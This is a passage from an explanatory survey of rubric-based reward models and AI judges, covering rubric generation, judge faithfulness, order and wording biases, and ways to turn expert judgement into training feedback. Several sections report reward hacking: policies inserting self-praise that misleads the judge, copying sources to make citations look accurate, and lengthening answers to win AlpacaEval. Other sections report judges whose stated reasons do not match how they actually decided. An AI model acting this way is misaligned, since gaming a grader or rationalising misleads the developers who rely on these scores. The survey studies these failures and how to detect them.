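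These soft scores measure how sure the judge is that an answer passes, which may not be the same as how well it passes. The paper tests them on pairs of answers from InfoBench and IFBench. Yes-or-no scoring tied 140 of the 488 InfoBench pairs, and soft scores chose the right answer in 98 of those. It tied 115 of the 444 IFBench pairs, and soft scores got 68 right, little better than tossing a coin. Soft scores also overturned some correct verdicts. Across all pairs, they were right on 83.6% of InfoBench and 70.9% of IFBench. Keeping the yes-or-no scores and breaking ties by coin toss would give about 78.3% and 70.4%. The paper's own comparison looks more favourable because its control replaces all the probabilities with random ones, including those for pairs that weren't tied.

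Preference pairs don't include a correct score for each answer, so the judge's reward depends on how its scores for the two letters compare. The judge scores each letter several times. Each score for the preferred letter earns 1 if it is above the other letter's average, and each score for the other letter earns 1 if it is below the preferred letter's average. Using averages makes the reward less noisy. For example, if the noise is normally distributed and the true gap between two letters equals the standard deviation of the judge's scores, comparing two single scores gives the right order 76% of the time, while comparing a single score with an average of four gives it 81%. In the generator's turn, a rubric earns 1 if the frozen judge scores the preferred letter higher, minus a penalty for length and repetition.

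### What joint training gains

The table gives average accuracy on the same ten tests, and every model started from Qwen3-8B. The pairwise figure for fine-tuning is for Rubric-RM, the OpenRubrics reward model.

| Training | Pairwise judge | Pointwise judge |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 58.9 | 57.3 |
| Fine-tuning on examples | 70.1 | 69.3 |
| Fine-tuning, then alternating reinforcement learning | 74.8 | 73.1 |

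Most of the improvement comes from fine-tuning. Alternating reinforcement learning adds 4.7 points for the pairwise judge and 3.8 for the pointwise one. *RUBRIC-ARROW* reports a 3-point lead over the strongest rubric-based rival, but its results also include a rival called RIFL, which scores 71.7% and reduces the lead to 1.4 points.

Many of the ten tests check whether an answer follows explicit instructions. On WritingPreferenceBench, which tests taste in writing, Rubric-ARM was right 63.2% of the time and Rubric-RM 60.3%. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

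Higher accuracy doesn't necessarily mean more complete rubrics. Rubric-ARM covered slightly fewer of RubricBench's human criteria for chat than Rubric-RM. This is consistent with Rubric-ARM's training, where a rubric with a single criterion earns full reward if that criterion happens to separate the two answers.

Both evaluators also improved policies trained with GRPO. Rubric-ARM raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's win rate on AlpacaEval from 33.5% to 56.2%, and *RUBRIC-ARROW*'s pointwise judge raised it to 50.9%. An AI judge decides these wins and tends to favour long answers. After AlpacaEval's correction for length, the starting model scored 36.2%, the policy trained with Rubric-ARM 44.8%, and the one trained with the pointwise judge 49.3%. The pointwise judge therefore seems to have produced the larger real improvement, with less of the gain coming from longer answers.

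### When every answer passes

Neither method changes a task's rubric once the policy starts training on that task. Suppose every letter the policy writes now names the loss, offers specific help, stays short and doesn't lecture. They all earn the full 12 points, so the policy learns nothing more from that request, although some letters may still be much better than others.

The policy may also have learned a behaviour that the rubric doesn't cover. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) cites a real case in which policies began to praise their own answers, with sentences such as "The following advice is the most relevant". This praise often misled the judge. Suppose three of eight letters contain a sentence like that, and a developer adds a criterion against it with a weight of 3, which brings the total weight to 15. The five letters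 without such a sentence still score 1, and the other three drop to 0.8. GRPO gives the five an advantage of 0.77 and the three an advantage of −1.29, so the policy has a training signal again.

It is hard for a developer to foresee all such faults in advance. The alternative is to examine the policy's outputs during training and add criteria as new faults and merits appear.

### Comparing new answers with old ones

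Rezaei and colleagues do this with a method called OnlineRubrics. Each request starts with a rubric that people wrote. Before each update to the policy, the method works as follows:

1. The current policy writes eight answers, and a control model writes eight more. The control is either the policy as it was before training or the policy from the previous step.
2. OpenAI's o3-mini compares the answers in pairs, one from each model. It looks for differences that the rubric doesn't cover, including signs of reward hacking, and turns them into weighted criteria.
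3. A further call merges duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria.
4. GPT-4.1-mini marks the policy's answers against the human criteria and the new ones, and GRPO uses the weighted total.

The researchers also offer a mathematical motivation. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of criteria and that the rubric contains only some of them. The rubric then steers training in a direction $g_R$ instead of the correct direction $g_U$, and the error has a limit:

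$$\|g_U - g_R\| \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\|^2\big]}\;\sum_{\text{missing}} |w_k|$$

The square root measures how strongly the policy's parameters respond to a typical answer. The sum adds up the weights of the missing criteria, so finding a missing criterion lowers the limit, provided it is part of the true reward.

One of the paper's examples shows how that can fail. A chemistry question asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric rewards answers that mention limewater turning milky. Rezaei and colleagues treat the statement that this reaction is specific to carbon dioxide as a merit missing from the rubric. But sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky, so a new criterion for that statement would reward a mistake.

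Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on 1,500 general requests with human-written rubrics. The "human criteria" column shows scores on separate requests, based only on criteria that people wrote. AI judges scored the answers for every column.

| Training | Human criteria | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, corrected for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4 | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 |
| Human rubrics, fixed | 61.0 | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 |
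| …plus criteria from single answers | 62.9 | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 |
| …plus comparisons with the starting policy | 62.7 | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 |
| …plus comparisons with the previous step | 63.2 | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 |

The paper's headline gain of up to 8 points over fixed human rubrics is in the AlpacaEval score before correction for length. After correction, the gain is 2.4 or 3.5 points, depending on the control model. Training with fixed human rubrics raised the uncorrected score by 16 points but slightly lowered the corrected score, so the policy may mostly have learned to write longer answers.

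The results don't show whether comparing answers is better than reading them one at a time. On the human criteria, the two approaches are within 0.3 points of each other. Comparison does better on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, but the single answers given to o3-mini all came from the starting policy, so they couldn't show habits that the policy developed during training. The benefit could come from reading new answers, from comparing them, or from both.

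The new criteria are also less precise than the human ones. For a question about making a chemical from glyoxal, people wrote that the response must include glyoxal as the starting material, which a judge can check immediately. For one of the new criteria, the judge must give a single yes-or-no verdict on whether the response gives a plausible route grounded in established principles, justifies each step, and distinguishes established reactions from speculative ones.

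### Adding facts and penalties

Comparing answers can't reveal a fact that all of them omit, so *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) gives the rubric generator access to search results. The model it trains, DR Tulu-8B, is a research agent that searches the web and scientific papers and writes a long report with citations. It began as Qwen3-8B and learned from about 16,000 examples generated by GPT-5 before reinforcement learning.

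For most requests, GPT-4.1 writes the first criteria after reading web search results on the question. These criteria stay in the rubric throughout training. At each step, GPT-4.1 also reads the policy's latest reports, the searches behind them and the current rubric. It then adds positive criteria that reward strengths or newly found facts the rubric doesn't cover, and negative criteria that penalise bad habits, such as copying retrieved text word for word to make citations look accurate.

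To stop the list from growing without limit, the method prunes the added criteria after each step. It deletes any criterion on which all the reports got the same score, then keeps only the remaining criteria whose scores have the highest standard deviations.

This rule keeps any criterion that separates the current reports, even an unimportant one. If a criterion is so vague that the judge marks it at random, its scores will vary a lot and the rule will probably keep it. The rule can also drop a penalty too soon. Once no report in a group copies its sources, scores on the criterion against copying don't vary, so the rule drops it, and GPT-4.1 has to detect copying again if it returns.

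In a small demonstration, Shao and colleagues trained a policy on a single request for a survey paper. Some of its answers unexpectedly contained Python code. The generator added criteria against irrelevant code, and the policy wrote less of it. With a fixed rubric that didn't mention code, the policy kept including it.

Access to search made the criteria more specific. A language model judged that 22% of the criteria GPT-4.1 wrote without search stated concretely what a report should contain, compared with 56% of the initial criteria written with search and 52% of those added during training.

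Reinforcement learning raised the average score of DR Tulu-8B's reports on four benchmarks to 65.6, close to the 64.9 of OpenAI's far more expensive Deep Research system. The paper gives the average before reinforcement learning as 53.9, but the four scores it lists average 54.5, so the gain is about 11 points. The changing criteria account for only a small part of this gain. In a separate comparison on three of the benchmarks, training with only the initial search-based criteria gave an average up to 2 points lower than training with changing criteria. The gap widened as training went on, as one would expect if a fixed rubric gradually stops being useful.

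A changing rubric also makes the reward harder to interpret. A report that scores 0.7 late in training was judged by different criteria from one that scored 0.7 at the start, so the reward may stay flat while the reports improve, or rise only because the new criteria are easier. Shao and colleagues found that the runs with the highest training reward didn't always do best on the benchmarks. Rezaei and colleagues avoid this problem by tracking progress on separate requests whose human-written rubrics never change.

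### What stops a model from approving its own work?

Suppose one model writes condolence letters, sets the criteria and judges the results. If it is slightly biased toward flowery language, it will reward flowery letters, learn to write more of them, and perhaps add a criterion for vivid imagery. The reward will keep rising even though bereaved people wouldn't prefer the letters. Preventing this requires evidence from outside the loop that can show when the model's judgements are wrong.

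In Rubric-ARM and RUBRIC-ARROW, the generator and judge are rewarded for agreeing with preference labels, so rating the policy's answers highly doesn't in itself increase their reward. But not all of the labels come from people. OpenRubrics draws partly on UltraFeedback, whose preferences come from an AI model. The labels also cover only answers that existed before the policy began to train. If the policy later develops a habit that none of those answers had, the labels can't show whether the judge handles it correctly. Collecting new preferences on the policy's latest answers would help, but it would require more labelling.

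OnlineRubrics keeps the human criteria in every rubric, which limits how far the standard can drift. But the general requests have only about ten human criteria each, and o3-mini adds about eight more. If the weights are similar, the added criteria account for more than two-fifths of the reward. Rezaei and colleagues compared several judges with human verdicts on answers to 500 requests from each of their two datasets, and chose GPT-4.1-mini for its balance of accuracy and cost. This comparison tested how well the judges applied human criteria, but not whether people would endorse the new ones.

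For DR Tulu, the outside information comes from retrieved documents, along with a judge and a generator that don't change during training. Shao and colleagues tested how much the method depends on GPT-4.1 by giving both jobs to Qwen3-8B, the model the policy started from. After 1,000 steps the policy averaged 58.3, compared with 59.6 with the GPT models. They conclude that the method doesn't need a stronger model. However, almost all of the improvement with Qwen3-8B was on one benchmark of scientific literature, where the score rose from 72.3 to 85.3, while the other three scores rose by 1.6 points or less. The literature benchmark gives credit for accurate citations, which a separate part of the reward also encouraged for the first 650 steps. Retrieved documents also can't settle which letter Amina would rather receive, although they can correct a false claim about a gene or a drug.

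Kimi K2, a large model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, comes closer to judging itself. According to its technical report, the model answers open-ended requests, then acts as its own critic and compares the answers in pairs. People supply much of what the critic works from, including a set of core values, criteria that annotators wrote for particular kinds of request, and rules against known tricks, such as opening with praise for the user or explaining why the answer is good. The critic can still weigh many of these standards against its own judgement of quality.

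Moonshot AI's outside signal comes from tasks whose answers a program can check. During reinforcement learning, the developers keep updating the critic on the policy's attempts at these tasks. They expect the improvement in judgement to carry over to requests that no program can check. That is plausible for accuracy and following instructions, which matter in both kinds of task, but a critic could get much better at spotting errors in mathematics and still overrate flowery letters. The developers also acknowledge that their rules may favour answers that sound confident, even when the question is ambiguous or subjective. Training on problems with one right answer is unlikely to correct that.

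## Do a judge's written reasons show how it decided?

A judge's written reasons often don't show how it decided. A judge can pick the better of two condolence letters for a reason no reader would accept, or describe an answer correctly and then return the wrong verdict. Training that rewards only the verdict can make the reasons worse.

Developers want written reasons for three purposes, and each needs its own evidence. One purpose is to improve the verdict. Comparing verdicts with and without reasons is enough to test this, even if the reasons are false or don't show how the judge decided. Han and Kim (2026), in *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, made this comparison with six low-cost judges. With criteria in English, agreement between judges from different companies rose from 0.71 to 0.78 when the judges wrote reasons first, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement.

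A person who uses the reasons to check a verdict needs them to show what decided it. If a judge's reasons for its verdict on a legal memo mention a repealed statute, a lawyer can look up the statute, but that reveals little about the judge if the memo's length really decided the verdict. In their survey, Chen and colleagues say that explicit criteria make assessment transparent. Rao and Callison-Burch are more cautious. Their toolkit requires a reason with every verdict, but they call such reasons post-hoc rationalisations that can't replace human review.

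A judge's reasons can also serve as feedback to a policy on what to fix. For that purpose, the faults the judge names must be real, and fixing them must improve the answer.

### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

Suppose people preferred letter B to letter A because B mentions Amina's father and offers to take over her shifts. A judge writes, "Letter B is better. It is longer, and its short paragraphs are easy to read." If training rewards only the verdict, this judgement earns full reward, even though it mentions neither the father nor the shifts.

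*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* measures this problem by comparing a judge's reasons with those of human experts. The comparison uses HelpSteer3, a set of preferences in which experts explained their choices. GPT-5 split each explanation into separate points and dropped generic remarks. Each judge then listed its five main reasons, and another language model matched them to the experts' points. No reason could match more than one point, so a judge couldn't cover everything with a single vague statement. The resulting score, called rationale consistency, is the average share of the human points that the judge found:

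$$RC = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{S_k}{|R_k|}$$

Here $|R_k|$ is the number of points the human expert made about pair k, and $S_k$ is the sum of the judge's matches, which can be partial. If the expert made four points and the judge matched one fully and another by half, the score is 1.5/4, or 0.375.

The best of the 19 models scored only about 0.4. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini chose the right answer about equally often, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. In one example, a user wanted advertisements of at most 100 characters for a game called Tips, and both models chose the right set. o3's rationale was that the other set broke the limit and never named the game. o3-mini's rationale instead cited the winning set's emoji, labels and a heading that claimed to respect the limit, and it matched none of the expert's four points.

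A score of 0.4 is hard to interpret without knowing how many of one expert's points a second expert would make. False reasons also don't lower the score, except by using up places in the list of five. The paper calls right verdicts with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment", but that term usually means that a model behaves well in training to hide different aims, which these experiments don't test for.

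The researchers repeated the comparison on creative writing, with three annotators for each of 350 samples. The models' ranking stayed similar, with a correlation of 0.85. However, the researchers removed every sample on which the annotators disagreed, leaving 207. Taste probably matters most in the samples they removed.

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter measure, counting how many of a judge's correct verdicts come with reasons that miss the decisive point. In one example, someone says they froze during a presentation, and the judge correctly prefers the sympathetic reply to the clinical one, but only because the sympathetic reply has bullet points. The table gives results on HelpSteer3.

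| Judge | Right verdicts | Share of right verdicts with wrong reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | 79.9% | 12.5% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 78.1% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5, thinking | 76.0% | 11.7% |
| RM-R1, Qwen version, 32B | 75.1% | 32.9% |
| RRM-32B | 74.7% | 59.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 40.0% |

The judges' accuracy differs by less than 6 points, but the share with wrong reasons ranges from 6% to 59%. Gemini-3-Pro's figure is too favourable, because the same model wrote the reference reasons and decided whether each judge's reasons matched them. Its decisions about matches agreed well with human ones, but that check covered only 53 judgements by one judge. For HelpSteer3, Gemini wrote the reference reasons by summarising experts' comments. For the study's two other datasets, it saw only the answers and the label and wrote a justification for the label, so those reference reasons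 are themselves rationalisations.

A judge that gives bad reasons may also train a worse policy. Lai and colleagues trained the same policy with two judges of about equal accuracy, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B. The reward rose in both runs, but the policy trained with RRM-32B got much worse on outside tests, while the one trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving. Across all the judges they tried, the policy's final performance had a correlation of 0.37 with the judge's accuracy on HelpSteer3, and 0.95 with the share of judgements that had both the right verdict and the right reasons. These correlations come from only a handful of judges, so one whose policy collapsed can have a large effect on them.

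Medical judgements show a similar mismatch. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked three language models whether chatbot replies left out something a patient needed to know. When a model and the clinicians agreed that a reply was incomplete, they fully agreed on what was missing only 24.6% of the time. In one case, the clinician wanted a warning against lifting weights that could drop on the patient's abdomen. The model instead flagged missing advice on when to seek help and on conditions such as pre-eclampsia.

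Both omissions can be real, so a different reason isn't always wrong. The models were also, at best, only slightly better than chance at separating complete replies from incomplete ones, so many of the shared verdicts were probably coincidences. There was little reason to expect the same explanation for those.

### Testing whether the judge follows its criteria

Comparing a judge's reasons with human ones shows whether they are good, but not whether they determined the verdict. The judge that preferred the bulleted reply may have accurately reported why. To find out what a verdict depends on, researchers change the criteria and run the judge again. Reversing a criterion should change the verdict, and so should removing one that the verdict depended on. Rewording a criterion or moving it down the list should make no difference.

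In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) reversed the meaning of HealthBench criteria and had a small judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, assess the same answers against them. The judge changed its verdict on only 16.8% of one model's answers and 32.2% of another's. When they instead kept the criterion and replaced an answer that met it with one that violated it, the verdict changed in 37.7% of pairs.

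These figures probably overstate the problem. An answer that gives no dose fails both "states the correct dose" and "states an incorrect dose", so its verdict should stay the same when one criterion replaces the other. Another small model wrote the reversed criteria, and some may not be true opposites, even though Bagaria and colleagues inspected them. Larger judges may also do better. Even so, faulty reversals probably don't explain most of these failures.

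Bagaria and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict verdicts from the criterion alone, without the answer, and it did better than chance. This is weaker evidence of a fault, because some criteria are harder to meet than others and their wording often shows it. The exam-style scoring method described earlier depends on this.

Han and Kim had Claude write 12 criteria for judging emotional-support conversations in four ways: as a plain requirement, as a negated sentence with the same meaning, with a condition, and with an equivalent exception. With English criteria, the six judges changed their verdicts in 12.1% of cases between the plain and negated versions, and in 11.0% between the condition and the exception. With Korean criteria, the figures were 14.1% and 14.9%. Random variation explains some of these changes, but five of the six judges were highly consistent when given the same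 request repeatedly.

A judge's verdict can contradict its written reasons. In one case, a criterion required the counsellor to end with a summary, and the Korean negated version said that the counsellor "does not finish the final turn without summarizing". Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly wrote that the counsellor had summarised the conversation but marked the criterion as violated, an error that someone reading only the explanation would have missed.

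Double negatives confuse people too, and developers can avoid some of these errors by stating requirements positively. A stronger judge also helps. On the cases built for this test, Claude Opus 5.5, which reasoned before answering, never changed its verdict between the plain and negated versions in English, and changed it 3.5% of the time in Korean. However, no person checked that the different wordings meant the same thing.

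The instructions around the criteria can also affect the judgement. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compared two ways of asking a judge to be impartial. The answer the judge usually preferred changed in 5 of 20 cases, but 20 cases are too few to estimate how common the problem is.

The order of the criteria has a clearer effect. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, had six open models score stories and news summaries on several criteria at once, and varied the order of the list. The position of a criterion affected its score in 58 of 60 tests. The largest gap between two positions was 0.80 points on a five-point scale. A condolence letter could therefore get a different score for warmth depending on whether warmth was listed first or last. Judging each criterion in a separate call, as Rao and Callison-Burch recommend, removes this problem.

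Writing reasons before a score doesn't remove a judge's bias towards certain places in the list of possible scores. Xu and colleagues had judges write feedback before each score, and rotated the five scores and their definitions so that each appeared equally often in every place. An unbiased judge would then choose each place 20% of the time. On news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the first place 11.5% of the time and the last 31.4%, while GPT-OSS-20B had the opposite bias. Telling the judges to ignore the order barely helped, but showing them two worked examples reduced the bias by about a third.

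Averaging scores over several orders instead of using one fixed order changed which of four answers scored highest on 15% to 41% of prompts. Some of these changes are probably broken ties, since one order gives whole-number scores and an average can give fractions. Either way, the choice of order affects which answer a policy learns from. Among the judges whose agreement with human scores improved with averaging, three random orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement that ten gave.

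The numbers used to label a scale can also affect a judge's decision. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbering of each scale but kept the definitions, so 1 might mean excellent and 5 poor. A judge that followed the definitions would choose the same descriptions as before. After the researchers converted the scores back and allowed for random variation, every judge was still affected to some degree. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) offers a partial remedy that turns the rubric into a fixed scoring specification and adjusts the final scores. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this method was generally robust to rewording and reordering, while methods that relied more directly on the original rubric tended to shift more.

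Researchers can also test whether the reasons leave out something that influenced the verdict. Suppose a judge scores the same letter twice, once with a label saying that a famous novelist wrote it. If the labelled letter scores higher and the judge praises the prose without mentioning the novelist, its explanation has left out the cause. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) changed labels in this way and found that judges frequently rationalised. It covers only summarisation and gives no confidence intervals, so it is better evidence that the problem exists than of how common it is.

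### Rewarding the reasons

If rewarding verdicts alone encourages bad reasons, developers can reward both. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, the grade that multiplies the verdict's reward is called average precision:

$$AP = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{k} P_k\, m_k$$

The judge lists its reasons in order of importance. $m_k$ is 1 if reason k matches a human reason and 0 if it doesn't, $P_k$ is the share of the first k reasons that match, and |R| is the number of human reasons. Suppose people preferred a letter because it mentions Amina's father and offers to take her shifts:

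| The judge's reasons, in order | Score |
|---|---|
| Father, shifts | (1 + 1)/2 = 1 |
| Father, length, shifts | (1 + 2/3)/2 = 0.83 |
| Length, father, shifts | (1/2 + 2/3)/2 = 0.58 |
| Father, shifts, an invented fault | (1 + 1)/2 = 1 |

A judge scores higher when it puts the human reasons first. But an invented fault doesn't lower the score if it comes after them, as the last row shows.

The researchers trained one judge with this combined reward and another on verdicts alone. The two chose the right answer about equally often during training, but their reasons developed differently:

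| Training | Rationale consistency, HelpSteer3 | Rationale consistency, creative writing | Reasons that praise one answer without comparing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1% | 23.9% | 17.8% |
| Verdicts only | 21.1% | 16.8% | 62.0% |
| Verdicts and reasons | 37.2% | 25.3% | 0.05% |

On creative writing, rewarding the reasons mainly kept rationale consistency from declining. Consistency was only 1.4 points higher than the untrained model's, but 8.5 points higher than that of the judge trained on verdicts alone. The higher consistency seems to help the policy. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a policy trained with the combined reward scored 69.1%, and one trained with the verdict-only judge scored 62.0%. On the test's other prompts, the scores were 21.2% and 19.1%, a difference small enough to be chance.

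Lai and colleagues give a judge a reward of 1 only if its verdict is right and a second model accepts its reasons, and 0 otherwise. The second model should reject a judgement that misses the decisive point or invents a fault. With Qwen3-14B, training on verdicts alone increased the share of right verdicts with wrong reasons on HelpSteer3 from 40.0% to 46.9%, while training on verdicts and reasons reduced it to 29.2%. With Qwen3-8B, training on verdicts alone made little difference, but training on verdicts and reasons still helped.

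Policies trained with a 14B judge averaged 59.1 over eight tests when the judge was untrained, 59.4 when it was rewarded only for its verdicts, and 61.7 when it was rewarded for both its verdicts and its reasons. However, Gemini-3-Pro wrote the reference reasons, and the verdict-only judge was trained without them. Some of the gain may therefore come from the information in Gemini's reasons about what is wrong with an answer.

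*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* reports that a judge rewarded only for its reasons gave verdicts that contradicted them. Rewarding both the reasons and the verdict prevents the worst contradictions, but it doesn't prove that the reasons determine the verdict. A judge could learn to list the points an expert would make and still choose the longer letter, if the longer letter is usually the right choice. To check for this, developers would have to repeat the tests with changed criteria and labels after training.

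Both methods need reference reasons for every pair, which are expensive to collect from people. Mathematical proofs allow a more direct check of the reasons. DeepSeekMath-V2, a 2025 system that writes and checks proofs, has a critic that looks for faults in a proof. A second checker, the meta-verifier, penalises the critic for reporting faults that aren't there. If the critic flags a division by zero in line 12, the meta-verifier can examine that line. Without this check, the critic could earn full reward for rejecting a bad proof even if the error it reported didn't exist.

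Some of this carries over to condolence letters. If a critic says that a letter never mentions Amina's father, a second model can check this against the letter. But such a check can't settle whether the tone is too formal, or whether that matters more than a missing offer of help. It also can't find faults the critic missed, so a critic that named no faults would pass every time. Rewarding the critic for the right verdict makes up for some of this, but for subjective tasks people still have to supply the right verdict.

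### Do the reasons help whoever reads them?

A true criticism may not be enough to fix an answer. Suppose a letter to Amina fails because it doesn't mention her father and because it lectures her on grief. A critic that points out only the first problem is right, but a policy that follows its advice will produce another letter that fails.

*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) studies this problem using requests that a system had denied for more than one reason. An exact check could show whether changing the facts named in an explanation would get the request approved. Three AI judges, without access to this check, rated whether the reasons in each explanation were correct. They gave 84% to 89% of explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5. They rated an explanation that passed the check higher than one that didn't only 56% to 62% of the time, where 50% is chance.

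A more specific question worked much better. One judge, Luna, reached 97% when asked whether changing exactly the named facts would get the request approved. Developers who want critiques that a policy can use should therefore ask whether following the advice would fix the answer, not just whether it is true. For a letter, the obvious test is to revise it as advised and have people compare the two versions.

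Critiques can also mislead the people who read them. A fair test would have some people judge pairs of answers without a critique and others judge them with a critique that sometimes supports the worse answer. Suppose people are right 70% of the time without a critique, 85% with one that supports the better answer, and 45% with one that supports the worse answer. If the critic is right 80% of the time, people will be right 0.8 × 85 + 0.2 × 45 = 77% of the time, so the critiques help. If the critic is right only 60% of the time, people will be right 69% of the time, slightly less often than without critiques, and a test that used only correct critiques would not show this.

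*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes a related experiment in which a reader predicts how a model will answer an altered version of a question, first without the model's explanation of its original answer and then with it. The reader can also decline to guess. In one set of results, GPT-3.5 wrote the explanations and GPT-4.1 was the reader. With the explanation, correct predictions rose from 44.5% to 58.6% of cases and wrong ones from 16.2% to 17.8%, so GPT-4.1 guessed more accurately as well as more often. The result was less clear for questions that overturned an assumption in the original. GPT-4.1 again guessed more often with an explanation, but the listed accuracy of its guesses fell from 60.4% to 58.7%, which is inconsistent with the other figures for the same questions.

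This is encouraging for people who want to predict a judge's behaviour, but it doesn't test whether critiques improve human judgement. A person may be easier or harder to mislead than GPT-4.1, and predicting a model's next answer is different from deciding which letter is better. For letters, a test of that would also need a standard the critique can't influence, such as the choices of bereaved people who read the letters without a critique.

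## How is expert judgement turned into feedback a model can learn from?

Developers can ask experts to write criteria, compare answers or comment on drafts, or use work that experts have already finished. These methods differ widely in cost, and none captures everything the expert knows. Lawyers who tried two of the methods on the same legal tasks ranked answers far better by comparing them than by scoring them against a rubric, but much of that advantage seems to come from a preference for longer answers.

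Experts often recognise good work more easily than they can say what makes it good. A senior lawyer may read two memos and know at once which one to send to the client. If asked for criteria, she'll probably list the relevant statute, the main precedent and a clear recommendation, but both memos may contain all three. She may have preferred the one with the weakest point in the client's case on the first page, and she might not think of that criterion until she sees a memo where the weak point appears only on page nine.

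| What the expert does | Cost | What it records | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a rubric | Hours per task, but a judge can reuse it on any number of answers | Requirements and their importance | Qualities the expert didn't foresee or can't put into words |
| Compares two answers | Minutes per pair | An overall preference | The reasons for it |
| Comments on drafts | Little, if the expert reviews drafts anyway | Particular faults and where they occur | Merits that nobody remarks on |
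| Produces finished work | Nothing extra, if the work is already public | A complete example of good work | Which features make it good, and what else would have been as good |

### Writing criteria

HealthBench's physicians wrote an average of nearly ten criteria per conversation, or about 185 per physician. PRBench, a 2025 collection of expert rubrics, covers professional questions in law and finance.

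Suppose one of these physicians writes criteria for a reply to the man with chest pain. An AI judge can apply "Tells him to call an ambulance before giving any other advice" without knowing much medicine, because the physician has already made the medical judgement. "Handles the emergency well" would leave that judgement to the AI. The physician then sets the points for each criterion, perhaps 10 for putting the ambulance first and 2 for explaining why a numb arm matters. A reply loses points if it suggests waiting to see if the pain passes.

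Legal criteria are harder to write because lawyers can often defend more than one conclusion. Suppose a memo has to decide whether an exchange of emails formed a contract. A criterion that requires the memo to find a contract would fail a careful memo that argues the opposite. In *SoK*, a review of ways to grade written legal answers, Nagl (2026) recommends giving credit for the argument instead. A memo would then meet the criterion if it stated what the law requires for acceptance and applied that to the emails.

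This still leaves open how to calculate the total score. If the first question is worth 4 points and the second 6, a writer who finds no contract never reaches the second question and can earn at most 4 out of 10. Scoring the memo out of 4 instead would let a much shorter piece of work earn full marks. Nagl concludes that the examiner has to set a rule for such cases.

A second expert can check a finished rubric by reading it, and developers can test whether an AI judge applies its criteria as experts would. Nagl reports that on 34 HealthBench criteria that physicians had agreed on, GPT-4.1's agreement with physicians fell within the range of the physicians' agreement with one another. But a rubric can pass both checks and still rank answers in the wrong order, because it may omit the most important quality. To detect this, developers need answers that experts have ranked or graded without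 the rubric.

Nagl describes a Polish study in which an AI judge graded three model-written legal judgments using an exam committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis. The AI judge gave them totals of 85 to 90 points out of 100, but the committee had failed all three for fundamental errors, with scores of 8 to 37. Either the AI judge missed the errors or the criteria didn't let one grave error outweigh everything else.

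Expert criteria can bring a model's judgements much closer to those of human graders. In one German study in Nagl's review, GPT-5 graded law students' exams with and without a sample solution and the examiners' grading scheme. Having both raised its agreement with the human graders from 0.31 to 0.60 in criminal law and from 0.58 to 0.91 in public law, where 1 is complete agreement. The scheme helped more than the solution. However, the study used only 87 scripts, and the same material reduced GPT-5.1's agreement with the graders.

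The main drawback is the expert time required. According to Nagl, each item in PLawBench, a Chinese test of legal practice, took experts about three hours, including the rubric. At that rate, 2,000 training tasks would take 6,000 hours, or roughly three lawyers working full time for a year. Gunjal and colleagues avoid most of this work by having a model write rubrics from reference answers, which they treat as a stand-in for expert supervision. This worked well for their medical and science questions, but it depends on good reference answers. Two lawyers may write quite different reference memos, and a rubric based on one could penalise the other.

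### Rubrics and comparisons on the same legal tasks

A lawyer can say which of two memos is better without explaining why, so comparisons might preserve knowledge that a rubric leaves out. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this by having lawyers use both comparisons and rubrics on the same 30 tasks. The tasks came from BigLaw Bench, a private test from the legal AI company Harvey, and included revising an indemnity clause in a client's favour and outlining a reply brief. Legal experts had already written a rubric of 2 to 26 criteria for each task, and other experts had reviewed it.

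The researchers needed answers with a known order of quality that didn't depend on either method. They told Claude Opus 4.6 to write answers that were excellent, good or intermediate in six respects: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgement and nuance. It wrote 50 versions of each task's answer at each level, so different lawyers usually saw different answers.

Fifty-one lawyers with a median of ten years' experience took part. For each task, a lawyer received one answer from each of the three levels and either scored all three with the rubric or compared them in pairs, with no ties allowed. No lawyer used both methods on the same task. The lawyers gave 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 preferences.

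| Measure | Rubric scores | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Answer from the higher level scored higher or won | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Median time per judgement | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

With three levels, a rank correlation of 1 means the order is correct, 0.5 means two neighbouring levels are swapped, and −1 means the order is reversed. Random orders average 0, so the rubrics did little better than chance.

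The correlations of 0.908 and 0.150 look much further apart than 66.9% and 54.2% because they combine the judgements of many lawyers. Each pair of levels on each task received about 17 comparisons. If each comparison is right 66.9% of the time and the errors are independent, a majority of 17 is right about 93% of the time. Pooling removes only random errors, so adding lawyers doesn't fix a rubric whose average scores are in the wrong order. The pooled comparisons ordered a given pair of levels correctly on 83% to 97% of tasks, while the pooled rubric scores did so on 53% to 60%.

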